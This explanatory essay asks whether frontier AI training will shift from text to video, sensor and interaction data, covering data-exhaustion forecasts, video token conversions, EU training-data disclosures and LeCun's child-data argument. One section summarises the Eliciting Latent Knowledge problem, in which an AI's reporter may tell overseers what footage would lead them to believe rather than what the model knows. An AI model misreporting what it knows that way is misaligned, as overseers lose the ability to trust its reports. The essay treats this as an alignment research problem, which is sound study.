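# Will future frontier AI systems be trained mainly on video, sensor and interaction data?

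## What the question asks and how to count a training mix

Frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, are large neural networks that developers train in stages. In the first and broadest stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict a very large body of data one piece, or token, at a time. A text token is a word or part of one. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule of thumb of about 0.8 English words per token. An image token is usually a small patch of the image or a numerical code for one. In later stages, developers adjust the network with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards the system based on the outcomes of its own attempts.

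The frontier systems of 2026 grew out of models trained mostly on human writing and code. The question is whether developers will come to train their best systems mainly on video, sensor logs from cars and robots, and interaction data, meaning records of what a system did and what happened next.

### Two forecasts

Some researchers expect non-text data to become the main training material, with text as one input among several, perhaps a minor one. Yang, Walker and colleagues argued early on, in *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* (2024), that text and video are both abundant online, that a network can learn from either by predicting what comes next, and that video holds information about the physical world that is hard to put into words. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), Tong, Fan and colleagues add that good text is finite and close to exhaustion, while the visual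 world offers an endless stream of data. They also call text "a lossy compression of reality" that drops much of the physics and geometry. A team at BAAI, a Chinese research institute, has already built a model of this kind. It pretrained *Emu3.5* (2025) on about 13 trillion tokens, most of them from the frames and transcripts of internet videos.

Others expect language to remain the backbone, meaning that developers first train a network on text and then attach other inputs or outputs, such as camera images or robot movements. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports, without endorsing, the boldest argument for this view, which is that language already captures whatever part of the world matters to people, so text may make other data redundant. A milder and more common argument is that sight and hearing are useful skills that a language model can learn from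 a modest amount of extra data. Spending has so far matched this forecast. Quartz describes world models, which predict how a situation will change, usually given an action, as "a side bet" next to the tens of billions that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google put into language models.

Both camps expect frontier systems to handle images and video, so the dispute is about proportion and priority. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that images make up 10 to 40% of multimodal training sets, and expected a significant non-text share to persist simply because vision is useful. Non-text data would have to far outweigh text before it did much to relieve a text shortage, because a mix that is one fifth images has only a quarter more material than the text alone.

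### Four readings of "mainly"

The simplest count is the share of tokens. That share varies widely in native multimodal pretraining, which trains one model from scratch on text and other data together. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) used 250 billion text tokens and 50 billion multimodal ones, while Tong and colleagues used 520 billion of each. The share can also overstate how much a model learns from a kind of data. From the second training stage onward, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open text model extended to images and audio, reads image and audio tokens but learns to predict only the text around them. Those tokens count toward the mix, but the model learns much less about images from them than it would if it had to predict them.

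A training mix can also be counted by compute. Training compute grows with the number of tokens times the number of parameters (the network's adjustable values) that process each one, so Epoch AI estimates that training a network thirty times as large on thirty times as much data takes 900 times as much compute. If a single network processes every token the same way, a data type's share of compute equals its share of tokens. The two shares can differ greatly for interaction data, because the system must first generate the experience it learns from. According to Epoch AI, DeepMind used roughly 100 times as much compute to simulate games for its Go program AlphaGo Zero as to train the network itself.

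A small amount of data could shape everything a model learns later if it comes early in training. *LoopVL* (2026) pretrained a language model on 75 billion text tokens, then connected it to a ready-made image encoder. It first trained only the connection, keeping both networks frozen, and then let the language model change. Text had therefore already formed the language model's internal features before it received any images. *Apertus 1.5* describes the same situation, in which a tokenized image is, to the model, "a text document in a language it has not seen before".

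Finally, "mainly" can refer to the data a system's abilities depend on. Finding out what a system could no longer do without video takes a second training run that leaves the video out, and few people pay for one at scale. The published evidence is also hard to interpret, according to Tong and colleagues, because most multimodal projects start from a pretrained language model. They train from scratch because it is difficult to separate the effects of the new data from those of the earlier training.

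These measures can give very different results for the same system. Suppose a developer pretrains a system on 15 trillion tokens of text, about the size of the largest text sets that Epoch AI knew of in 2024, and then on 20 million hours of video, which come to 18 trillion tokens at the conversion rate worked out below. Video then makes up 55% of the system's tokens, and also 55% of its training compute if one network processes everything. By order of learning, it is a language model with video added. If the developer sells it as a tool for writing software, its useful abilities may depend almost wholly on the text. The token count is relevant to whether developers will run out of data. Order and dependence seem to be better guides to which concepts the system forms, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to check.

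### From hours of video to tokens

The conversion is plain arithmetic on three assumptions. Let a model sample one frame a second, as Tong and colleagues did with their training video, and let each frame become 256 tokens. The second assumption follows Google's earlier documentation for its Gemini models, which *How does Gemini process videos?* quotes as giving 258 tokens a frame. Then:

tokens per hour = 1 frame per second × 256 tokens per frame × 3,600 seconds = 921,600

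If 500 hours of new video reach YouTube every minute, a year of uploads is 262.8 million hours, or about 242 trillion tokens. That is close to the 300 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues estimate for the usable stock of public human text.

The figure of 500 hours of video uploaded per minute is old. Wyzowl still lists it in 2026, but Expanded Ramblings' *YouTube Statistics and User Count for 2024* dates it to 2020, and Statista's series is titled *Hours of video uploaded to YouTube every minute as of February 2022*. BloggersPassion's *YouTube Statistics 2026* gives a newer count of more than 20 million videos a day, but not their length. If 500 hours a minute still held, the average video would last a little over two minutes, which is believable on a site full of short clips. If the average were 6.5 minutes, as in the *Emu3.5* collection, uploads would run at about 1,500 hours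 a minute and the yearly total would triple.

The number of tokens per second of video changes the result much more than that. Google's current *Media resolution* documentation gives a default of 70 tokens per frame for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, and 280 at high resolution. These settings apply to video that customers submit, and training may use others. Epoch AI's central guess is 22 text-equivalent tokens per second of video, because it expects encoders to improve. It notes that Chameleon-34B used 1,024 tokens for a single image. The *Emu3.5* team dropped redundant frames and kept an average of 0.27 per second. The table applies these choices to the same 262.8 million hours.

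| Conversion | Tokens per second | Tokens per hour | One year of uploads, in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central guess of Epoch AI | 22 | 79,200 | 21 trillion |
| Rule of thumb of Villalobos and colleagues | 30 | 108,000 | 28 trillion |
| *Emu3.5* frame rate, 256 tokens a frame | 69 | 248,832 | 65 trillion |
| 1 frame a second, 70 tokens a frame | 70 | 252,000 | 66 trillion |
| 1 frame a second, 256 tokens a frame | 256 | 921,600 | 242 trillion |
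| 1 frame a second, 1,024 tokens a frame | 1,024 | 3,686,400 | 969 trillion |
| 24 frames a second, 256 tokens a frame | 6,144 | 22,118,400 | 5,813 trillion |

The same footage produces about 280 times as many tokens in the bottom row as in the top one. At 70 tokens a frame, the 20 million hours of video in the invented system above come to only 5 trillion tokens, and video's share of the mix falls from 55% to 25%, though the footage is unchanged. A developer could also make a mix "mostly video" by raising the frame rate, which adds thousands of nearly identical frames. So a claim that a model's training data is mostly video means little without the frame rate and the tokens per frame.

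The 242 trillion and 300 trillion figures also don't measure quite the same thing. The text estimate already leaves out poor material and allows for repeated passes over the good part, while the video figure counts every upload, including duplicates and still images. Epoch AI's high-end scenario assumes that quality filters remove 80% of the data, and the same cut would leave 48 trillion tokens from a year of YouTube. But a year of uploads is a small part of all online video, which Epoch AI puts at around 10 trillion seconds. That is 220 trillion tokens at its central rate and about 2,600 trillion at 256 tokens a second. Before any filtering, video could therefore add anything from roughly three quarters of the text stock to more than eight times that stock. No conversion rate measures how much a model learns from a token of video compared with a token of text.

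### Why the mix bears on a model's concepts

A model's ontology is the set of concepts in which it represents the world. The training mix's effect on ontology matters because people may need to get facts from a model that they cannot check themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical case that depends on translating the model's concepts into people's. An AI system runs a vault with many sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The core of the system is a predictor that takes in camera footage and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would record next. Another model learns to imitate people's judgements of such footage, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage would win approval.

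People will approve some of those actions because the footage misleads them. A thief may have swapped the diamond for a fake, or tampered with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the trick somewhere in its internal state, but the people judging the footage see only a diamond on its pedestal. The paper calls this hidden information latent knowledge.

The obvious remedy is to train a "reporter" that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can supply the right answers only for situations they understand, and two different kinds of reporter would fit all of those answers. One, a direct translator, maps the predictor's concepts onto human ones and answers truthfully. The other, a human simulator, works out what a person who watched the footage would believe and gives that as its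 answer. The two disagree only when the footage fools people, and those are the cases someone would want to ask about.

How hard the direct translator's job is depends on the predictor's ontology. In the paper's example, people think of the diamond as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack", while the predictor has a separate variable for whatever occupies each position (x, y, z). Translation is easy here because the translator can search the positions for the diamond and check which human description covers that spot. If there are more layers between the two descriptions (molecules, then atoms, then fields), the translator may have to become very complicated, while the human simulator stays the same size. A training process that favours simple reporters would then select the human simulator instead of the direct translator.

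Text seems to make this easier because people wrote it, choosing their words according to their own concepts. A model predicts the next word of a diagnosis or a court judgment better if it tracks what the writer took to be an infection or a fraud, so training pushes it to represent infections and frauds roughly as people do. Camera footage instead depends on light, surfaces and motion. To predict the next frame, a video model may come to track where objects are and how fast they move (an example from a talk by Christiano, announced in Gerlach's *Eliciting latent knowledge*), but nothing in the target requires it to sort those objects as people do. *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex*, a page of reading notes, says that people generate most text while cameras generate video, and that language models copy human mental representations. *AGI Is Not Multimodal*,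 an essay in The Gradient, says the most shocking result of next-token prediction is that it produces models with a deeply human-like understanding of a world they have never observed as people do.

The argument is partly right, but it overstates how much video differs from text. People decide what to film, talk over it, and film objects they built to suit their own categories. To predict what a cook does when the milk boils over, a model needs some representation of what the cook wants. *Emu3.5* even includes transcripts of the speech in the training sequence. A log of a robot's joint angles has almost none of this. "Non-text data" therefore covers everything from narrated cookery lessons to raw sensor readings, and a shift toward narrated video would change much less than a shift toward sensor readings.

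A more serious weakness is that a network trained to predict text has reason to represent human concepts but may not use them in its own reasoning. Christiano and colleagues think language models may do at least some of their processing in ways that are quite alien and have no short explanation. They argue that as these models improve, it becomes less clear whether a model's words explain its own beliefs or merely predict what a person would say. A pure text predictor is trained to be something very like the human simulator. Text pretraining probably does give people and the model a shared vocabulary for questions. Christiano and colleagues accept that a model understands a question if it can predict how people would answer almost any query about what the terms mean. A model with a language backbone would pass that test far more readily than a network trained only on footage, but it is still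 unclear whether its reporter would translate what the model knows or simulate a person's answer.

Christiano and colleagues reason about worst cases, so their vault example shows that a method could fail, but not how likely it is to fail. The word "alien" can also describe three different situations, and translation has different problems in each.

A model might have concepts with no human counterpart. For example, a system might forecast society from principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what any individual believes or wants. Or the vault's system might exploit a fact about transistors that no person knows. People could not be told the reason for such a plan until they had learned the concept, but they could still be told that the diamond is gone.

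A model might instead have familiar concepts but arrange them differently. Koepke and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a car. Both a vision model and a language model represent cars, but the vision model's nearest match to the picture is another car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. The risk is that if people teach both models a rule from a handful of examples, each may extend it to whatever it groups as similar, and so apply the rule to different cases.

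Or the model might describe the world at a finer grain than people use, as with the positions in the vault. The right function could compute every fact in human terms from such a description, but it is hard to find that function and recognise it as the right one. Christiano and colleagues regard the extreme version, a machine that represents only atoms, as a useful picture but an unlikely outcome. They worry most about messy mismatches that can't be described as higher-level or lower-level abstractions.

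If moving to video and sensor data has a characteristic effect on a system's concepts, a reasonable guess is that it makes them finer-grained, because predicting a frame rewards detail about position and motion that a sentence leaves out. Concepts with no human counterpart depend less on the training mix. They could appear in a system trained on any material, including text, once it predicts some part of the world better than people can.

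## The forecast that public text will run out

People who expect a shift to video often argue that training sets are growing much faster than people write, so developers will soon run short of text and have to look elsewhere. The best-known evidence comes from Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, who estimated in 2024 how much public human-written text is suitable for training and in what year the largest models would use all of it.

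### Counting the web

They started with the indexed web, the pages that search engines can find. They took Google's index as a stand-in and inferred that it holds about 250 billion pages, with a wide 95% interval of 100 billion to 1,200 billion. For the length of a page they turned to Common Crawl, a free archive of scraped pages from which developers build most open training sets. An average page there has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, not counting the code that lays it out, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. The middle values give:

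250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues simulated the whole range of each input instead of multiplying the middle values. They got a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They also estimated the total from how much text internet users upload, which they put at 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024 and about 3,100 trillion across all years. They treat the all-years figure as an upper bound because it includes closed platforms that search engines cannot reach.

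Much of the indexed web is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers can use between 10 and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. They based this on other groups' experiments. One group filtered Common Crawl to a fifth of its size and got its best results from only half of what remained. Another discarded less and still produced a training set that worked better than hand-picked collections.

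A second correction raises the total again, because a model can learn from the same text several times, though it learns less on each pass. Experiments suggest that rereading can make a training set as useful as one 3 to 15 times its size. The forecast caps the gain at 5 times, because reaching 15 would take far more passes than developers usually make.

Villalobos and colleagues published an estimate of 300 trillion "effective" tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens and counting them three times gives roughly the same figure, so the estimate represents only about 100 trillion different tokens. The possibility of training on the same text repeatedly doesn't weaken the forecast, because the forecast already includes it.

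### When training sets would catch up

Villalobos and colleagues looked at about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024 to see how fast developers use text. The training sets grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and the largest in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. (Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion.) On their assumptions, the stock of public text grows by only 0 to 10% a year. If training sets kept growing at their past rate, they would pass 1,000 trillion tokens by the end of the decade.

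They doubted that it would, since larger training sets only pay off with more compute, and chips, electricity and money all limit compute. So they made a second projection from the compute that developers could plausibly afford. It rests on two rules of thumb. Training takes about 6 operations for each parameter and each token, and a developer gets the most from a fixed budget by using about 20 tokens per parameter. With C for compute, N for parameters and D for tokens:

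C = 6 × N × D and D = 20 × N, so D = √(20 × C ÷ 6)

A developer with a hundred times the compute would therefore want ten times the data. Villalobos and colleagues gave the two projections equal weight, and the combined projection reaches the size of the stock in 2028. A training run at that point would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations and, by the formula, about 400 trillion tokens, which is roughly the stock they expect by then. Their 80% interval for the date is 2026 to 2032.

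The date also depends on overtraining, which means training a model on much more text than the rule recommends. Developers may overtrain a small model because it costs less to run for customers than a larger one. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that overtraining by a factor of 5 would bring the date forward to 2027, and by a factor of 100 to 2025. They thought even a factor of 100 might sometimes be the most profitable choice. The larger Llama 3 model, with 70 billion parameters, was overtrained by a factor of about 10.

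### Why the date moved

Two years earlier, in *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) had expected high-quality text to run out in 2024. Their table gives median dates in decimal years, with 90% intervals in brackets, for each kind of data and each way of projecting demand.

| Stock | If training sets follow their past trend | If training sets follow projected compute |
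| --- | --- | --- |
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.5–2025.7) | 2024.1 (2023.2–2025.3) |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4–2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6–2048.9) |
| Images | 2046 (2037–2062.8) | 2038.8 (2032–2049.8) |

The bottom row covers a separate line of models, trained on images, whose training sets were growing at their own pace. A frontier system that turned to images to make up for missing text would use them up at the pace of text, so the row is less encouraging about replacing text with images than it looks. In the 2024 paper, Villalobos and colleagues converted the whole online stock of images and video into text-equivalent tokens. They got 300 trillion for images and 1,350 trillion for video, and concluded that neither is large enough to prevent a bottleneck.

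Two findings by other researchers led Epoch to forecast that text would run out later. In 2022 its team had counted as high-quality only an even mix of web text and curated material such as books and scientific papers, about 10 trillion tokens in all. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web text can train a better model than curated collections do, which raised the estimated stock about fivefold. The finding that models can be trained repeatedly on the same data raised the estimate another two to five times. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, explained the change while it was under way to Quach (2024), in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* Stanford's annual *AI Index Report* had just repeated the old date, and Sevilla said his team had become less sure how much it matters to train only on high-quality text.

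The first forecast came true on time by its own measure. In 2024 Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens, more than the 10 trillion that the Epoch team had counted as high-quality. Training sets kept growing because developers had learned to use text that the forecast left out. That is some reason to expect the 2028 date to move later too, but not a strong one, because the new estimate already includes both of the gains that moved the old date. Even in 2022 the team did not think that running out of text would stop progress. In a poll, Epoch staff put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040 at about 20%.

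### Since the 2024 forecast

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start Safe Superintelligence, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that the field had reached peak data. He compared data to a fossil fuel, because there is only one internet, and predicted that pretraining as people knew it would end. His date is more than three years earlier than Epoch's median, but the two claims may not conflict. Epoch estimated when developers would have used all the text worth using, and a developer who already has the best text could notice diminishing returns well before that. Sutskever said that agents, model-written data, and more computation when a model answers might come next, but he didn't mention video.

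Developers have since published only scattered figures for their training sets. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens for V3 in December 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen team reported 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* cites a technical report's figure of roughly 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot used those tokens to continue training an existing text model, so they are only part of K2.5's pretraining data. If the largest sets held 10 trillion tokens in 2024, growth of 2.4 times a year would put them at 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. Qwen3 was ahead of that trend, but it is unknown whether the most expensive systems of 2026 have kept to it, because their developers publish no totals.

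Models have kept improving through September 2026, but that doesn't rule out text as a limit. Villalobos and colleagues expected progress to continue for a while after the text was used up, because developers can enlarge a model without enlarging its training set. In their simplified calculation with 300 trillion tokens, this strategy yields as much improvement as another hundredfold increase in compute would have yielded with enough data, and then levels off. Developers have also come to rely more on training a system on its own attempts at tasks, which requires tasks with checkable results rather than more web text.

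### Does scarce text lead to video?

Suppose that the forecast is right and text does run short around 2028. Because training sets grow by a constant factor, any new material only postpones the date, by an amount that is easy to work out:

delay in years = ln(enlarged stock ÷ old stock) ÷ ln(2.4)

Doubling the stock of public text delays the forecast date by about nine and a half months. When Epoch raised its estimate of the stock from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens, its forecast date moved by about four years, close to the 3.9 years the formula gives. The table applies the formula to several possible additions to the 300 trillion tokens.

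| Added material | Tokens added | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year of OpenAI's output, at its early 2024 rate | 46 trillion | 2 months |
| One year of YouTube uploads at 256 tokens a second, with 80% filtered out | 48 trillion | 2 months |
| 10 million people typing for 8 hours a day, for a year | 88 trillion | 3.5 months |
| All online video, at the central rate in Epoch AI's scaling analysis | 220 trillion | 7.5 months |
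| All online images, as Villalobos and colleagues count them | 300 trillion | 9.5 months |
| All online video, as Villalobos and colleagues count it | 1,350 trillion | 1.9 years |
| All online video, at 256 tokens a second | 2,600 trillion | 2.6 years |

The YouTube row uses the old figure of 500 hours of video uploaded per minute. The last four rows are generous because they apply no quality filter, and all the visual rows count a visual token as equal to a text token. Even so, all online video would delay running out of data by less than three years. The typist scenario comes from Villalobos and colleagues, who estimate the typists' wages at hundreds of billions of dollars.

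On the other hand, a text shortage could make video the main source of training data. If a developer used all the text and video in Villalobos and colleagues' estimates, video would make up 82% of the tokens. To reach that share, the developer would have to collect nearly everything online and find most of it worth the compute.

A shortage of text also isn't a reason to choose video over other kinds of data. Developers who wanted only volume would do better with genome sequences, for which Villalobos and colleagues cite a forecast of 2 to 40 million terabytes a year by 2025, but nobody has shown that a language model learns much of general use from them. Developers choose data for what models can learn from it, so the case for video depends on what models can learn from video. A text shortage only makes that case more urgent.

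Private text is closer to what developers already use. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that content platforms such as Facebook and messaging apps such as WhatsApp each hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens, and that using both would delay the bottleneck by about a year and a half. They thought developers were unlikely to do this, because training on private messages would gravely violate people's privacy and the data is split among competing companies. Developers have nevertheless gained private text from people's conversations with their products. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings, and Google lists chats with its Gemini apps.

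Further gains from better filtering will probably be smaller. Filtering supplied the largest single gain between the two Epoch editions, but Villalobos and colleagues found that later selection methods were worth about as much as a modest increase in data, in one case 20%. Learning more from each token is more promising because it improves every year and so could keep pace with demand, which a fixed stock of text cannot do. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year, which is as fast as training sets grow. They don't know how much of that reduction comes from using less data. If most of it does, the supply of text might never limit training.

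### Model-written text

Developers can also use one model to generate as much training text as they want for the next. The risk is that a model's output is more uniform than the human writing it learned from, so each generation trained on the last one's text loses some variety. Quach describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly trained a Meta model on such output, and a passage about the architecture of an old church turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

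The damage is much smaller if developers keep human text in the mix. Model-written data also works well where a program can check the result. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that solves geometry problems, learned entirely from generated examples. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues called model-written data one of the most promising ways around the bottleneck, but said it had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and programming. They said it was unclear whether it would work for ordinary prose.

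By 2026 frontier developers were routinely using synthetic data. OpenAI generated text, images, audio and video for GPT-6 Astra with its own earlier models, including GPT-5.6, and used specialised models to fill in languages and subjects where data is scarce. Google names its Gemini 3 models as a source of generated data. Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models among the training material for Claude Sonnet 5.5. None of the three companies says how much it used. So there is good evidence that model-written text is a useful supplement, but no public evidence that it can replace most human text.

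Text written by models would probably change a new model's concepts less than raw footage would, since the words and categories are still human ones. But the new model would learn them secondhand, picking up an earlier model's understanding of "fraud", for example. If the text becomes more uniform with each generation, the finer distinctions that only some people draw would presumably disappear first. Data that a program checks has a different effect. A proof checker accepts any valid proof, however strange a mathematician would find it, so training on such proofs doesn't push the model toward human ways of thinking about the problem.

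### What developers disclose

Model cards and system cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model, contain little about the training mix. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google calls the model natively multimodal. Anthropic describes the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a proprietary mix of public web material, public and private datasets, and other sources. The advocacy group Open Future examined the equivalent passages for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and new Mistral models, and concluded in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that they fell far short of what European law requires.

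Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required anyone who places a new general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. For each type of data, developers tick one of three size bands, then answer yes-or-no questions about sources, such as whether they used licensed or synthetic data.

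Developers were slow to publish the required summaries of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five in January 2026, none of them from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to impose fines. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three work, counted 39 summaries. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80, and 46 models that in the lab's preliminary view still lack one. Those 46 include the video generators Veo 3.1 from Google and Sora 2 from OpenAI, and several of Google's Gemini Robotics models, which are among the systems where video and robot data would matter most.

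Of the three frontier developers that reported, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI filed summaries for single models, while Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family. The bands for the Gemini family come from Maynard's comparison.

| Type of data | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3 Pro family | Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
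| Images | More than 1 billion | More than 1 billion | More than 1 billion |
| Audio | More than 1 million hours | More than 1 million hours | Not applicable |
| Video | More than 1 million hours | More than 1 million hours | Not applicable |

Anthropic says it built one of the strongest models of 2026 without any video or audio in the training data. Video may still help, but a developer could evidently reach the frontier that year without it.

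OpenAI lists video in its summary but says it represented the audiovisual material "in part through transcripts, captions, or metadata", and it describes the whole collection as one for a model that outputs text. An hour of that footage may therefore have reached the model as a transcript, which is more human language. Google, by contrast, says that Gemini 3 Pro's pretraining data included video, which it defines as a sequence of image frames that may come with sound.

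Transcripts add little text. At 150 words a minute, an hour of continuous talk makes about 11,000 tokens, compared with 921,600 for an hour of frames in the earlier conversion. If every video uploaded to YouTube in a year were continuous talk, the transcripts would come to about 3 trillion tokens, or 1% of Epoch's estimate of the stock of public text.

### Which shares remain unknown

The bands are too broad to show the mix of data a model was trained on. The top band for video begins at a million hours, which is 0.08 trillion tokens at Epoch AI's central rate and 0.92 trillion at 256 tokens a second. The top band for text begins at 10 trillion tokens. A developer just over both thresholds would report the top band for each, with video making up between 1 and 8% of the combined tokens. The developer of the invented system described earlier would report the same two bands, although its share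 of video was 25 or 55%, depending on the tokens per frame. The top text band also covers very different models. Maynard points out that it includes both the most advanced systems and SmolLM3-3B, an open model with only three billion parameters.

This is partly deliberate. The European Commission explains in its notice that developers need not disclose the exact mix, because it wanted to protect trade secrets. The form has an optional field for how developers turned data into tokens and how often they sampled video, and OpenAI entered "N/A" there. Nobody audits the answers, as Maynard notes in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*.

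Outsiders therefore don't know what share of the tokens in GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3 Pro came from images, audio or video, or what share of the compute went into them. Since one summary covers every stage of training, they also can't tell how much of the video came early enough to shape the model's first concepts, or whether the models had to predict video or only took it as input. None of the three developers has disclosed its share of model-written text. Interaction data is even harder to measure, because developers may leave "dynamic datasets" out of their size estimates, and these could include records of a system's own attempts. None of the three reported any other type of data, such as sensor logs, under the heading the form provides for it. Part of the mix is public only for Claude Opus 5, which used no video or audio, but Anthropic has not disclosed how the rest divides between text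 and images.

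## LeCun's argument from the four-year-old child, and the JEPA models

Even if text doesn't run short, video could become the main training material because text is a poor source for learning how the physical world works. Yann LeCun is the best-known advocate of that view. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He starts by comparing the text used to train a language model with what a child sees in its first four years.

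### Two versions of the calculation

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, assumed that a large language model trains on 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each. He assumed that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and that the 2 million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about 10 bytes a second. Then:

text = 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

child = 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes = 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

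The child has taken in 58 times as much data as the model, which LeCun rounded to 50. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read the model's training text, while a child takes in as many bytes in about 300 waking hours.

By 2026 LeCun was using different numbers. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, an account of his talk at the RAISE Summit in Paris, gives about 10¹⁴ bytes each for the text and the child.

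| Input | 2024 version | Later version | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text, in bytes | 2 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ | 5 times more |
| Hours awake | 16,000 | 16,000 | None |
| Rate through the optic nerves | 20 megabytes a second | About 2 megabytes a second | 10 times less |
| Child's visual input, in bytes | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ | 10 times less |
| Child's total ÷ text total | 58 | 1.15 | 50 times less |

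The text figure rose because training sets grew. gentic.news' *The Intelligence Gap* gives LeCun's newer figure as 30 trillion words. That is about 38 trillion tokens, close to the 36 trillion that Alibaba reported for Qwen3.

The child's figure fell because LeCun cut his estimate of the optic nerves' data rate from about ten bytes a second per fibre to about one. He gives the rate only roughly. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him as putting it at about 1 megabyte a second, "give or take", which would make the child's total about 6 × 10¹³ bytes. The lower rates are probably more accurate. The 2024 post *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* compares his original figure of 20 megabytes a second with another estimate of about 2 megabytes a second for both eyes.

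When the ratio of the child's data to a language model's was 50 to 1, LeCun could say that models had seen too little, but at 1 to 1 he needs a further premise, either that visual data teaches more per byte or that children learn more from each byte than models do. The 300 trillion tokens in the Epoch forecast would be 6 × 10¹⁴ bytes, about five times the child's total, so the ratio will probably keep falling. LeCun still concludes that "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text".

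### Do bytes measure what can be learned?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, has replied that people's visual input compresses to under 1 megabyte a second. At that rate a four-year-old has received less than 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes, at most three times the 2024 text figure. But a fair comparison would also compress the text, and neither man gave a figure for that. At LeCun's 2 bytes a token, the text already takes up half the space it would as ordinary characters, and compression could shrink it further.

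LeCun agrees that video is more redundant than text, but counts that as an advantage. According to Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, he argues that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. The network learns by predicting a hidden part of its data from the rest, which is possible only if the parts depend on one another. A perfectly compressed file would look like noise to it. When a ball rolls behind a sofa and comes out the other side, the later frames are predictable from the earlier ones because the ball continued to exist. This is a good reason not to discount video for being compressible, but an hour of video of a blank wall is redundant too, and it adds a great many bytes with almost nothing to learn from.

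The result also depends heavily on the unit. The child's 16,000 hours of visual input are 58 times larger than the text in LeCun's 2024 comparison when measured in optic nerve bytes. But 16,000 hours of video at one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame come to about 15 billion tokens, roughly a 700th of the 10 trillion text tokens in that comparison.

Language is the one kind of data that children clearly get less of than AI models. Frank (2023) estimates that a five-year-old has heard at most about 60 million words, while DeepMind trained its Chinchilla model on a trillion tokens. A child learns to talk from something like a 17,000th of the data. LeCun could explain this by saying that children already know from seeing and touching what many words refer to. Alternatively, children may be born with a better way of learning language, and counting bytes can't show which explanation is right.

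Children born blind are a harder case for LeCun's argument, because they get no visual data and still learn to reason and plan. In the Fridman interview, he said that touch has a similar bandwidth to vision, and hearing a little less. If so, his claim that children need rich contact with the world could still hold, but vision would be only one way of getting it.

Evolution supplies part of what a child knows. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe the "core knowledge" hypothesis, which holds that people are born with, or develop very early, mental systems for objects, space, number and other agents. Researchers have found that chicks also have some early expectations about how objects behave. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes, a tiny fraction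 of the 10¹⁵ bytes in LeCun's estimate. But natural selection shaped it over hundreds of millions of years, and a newly initialised network has nothing comparable. If core knowledge is real, some of what LeCun credits to 16,000 hours of watching was there from the start.

### What text-trained systems have done since

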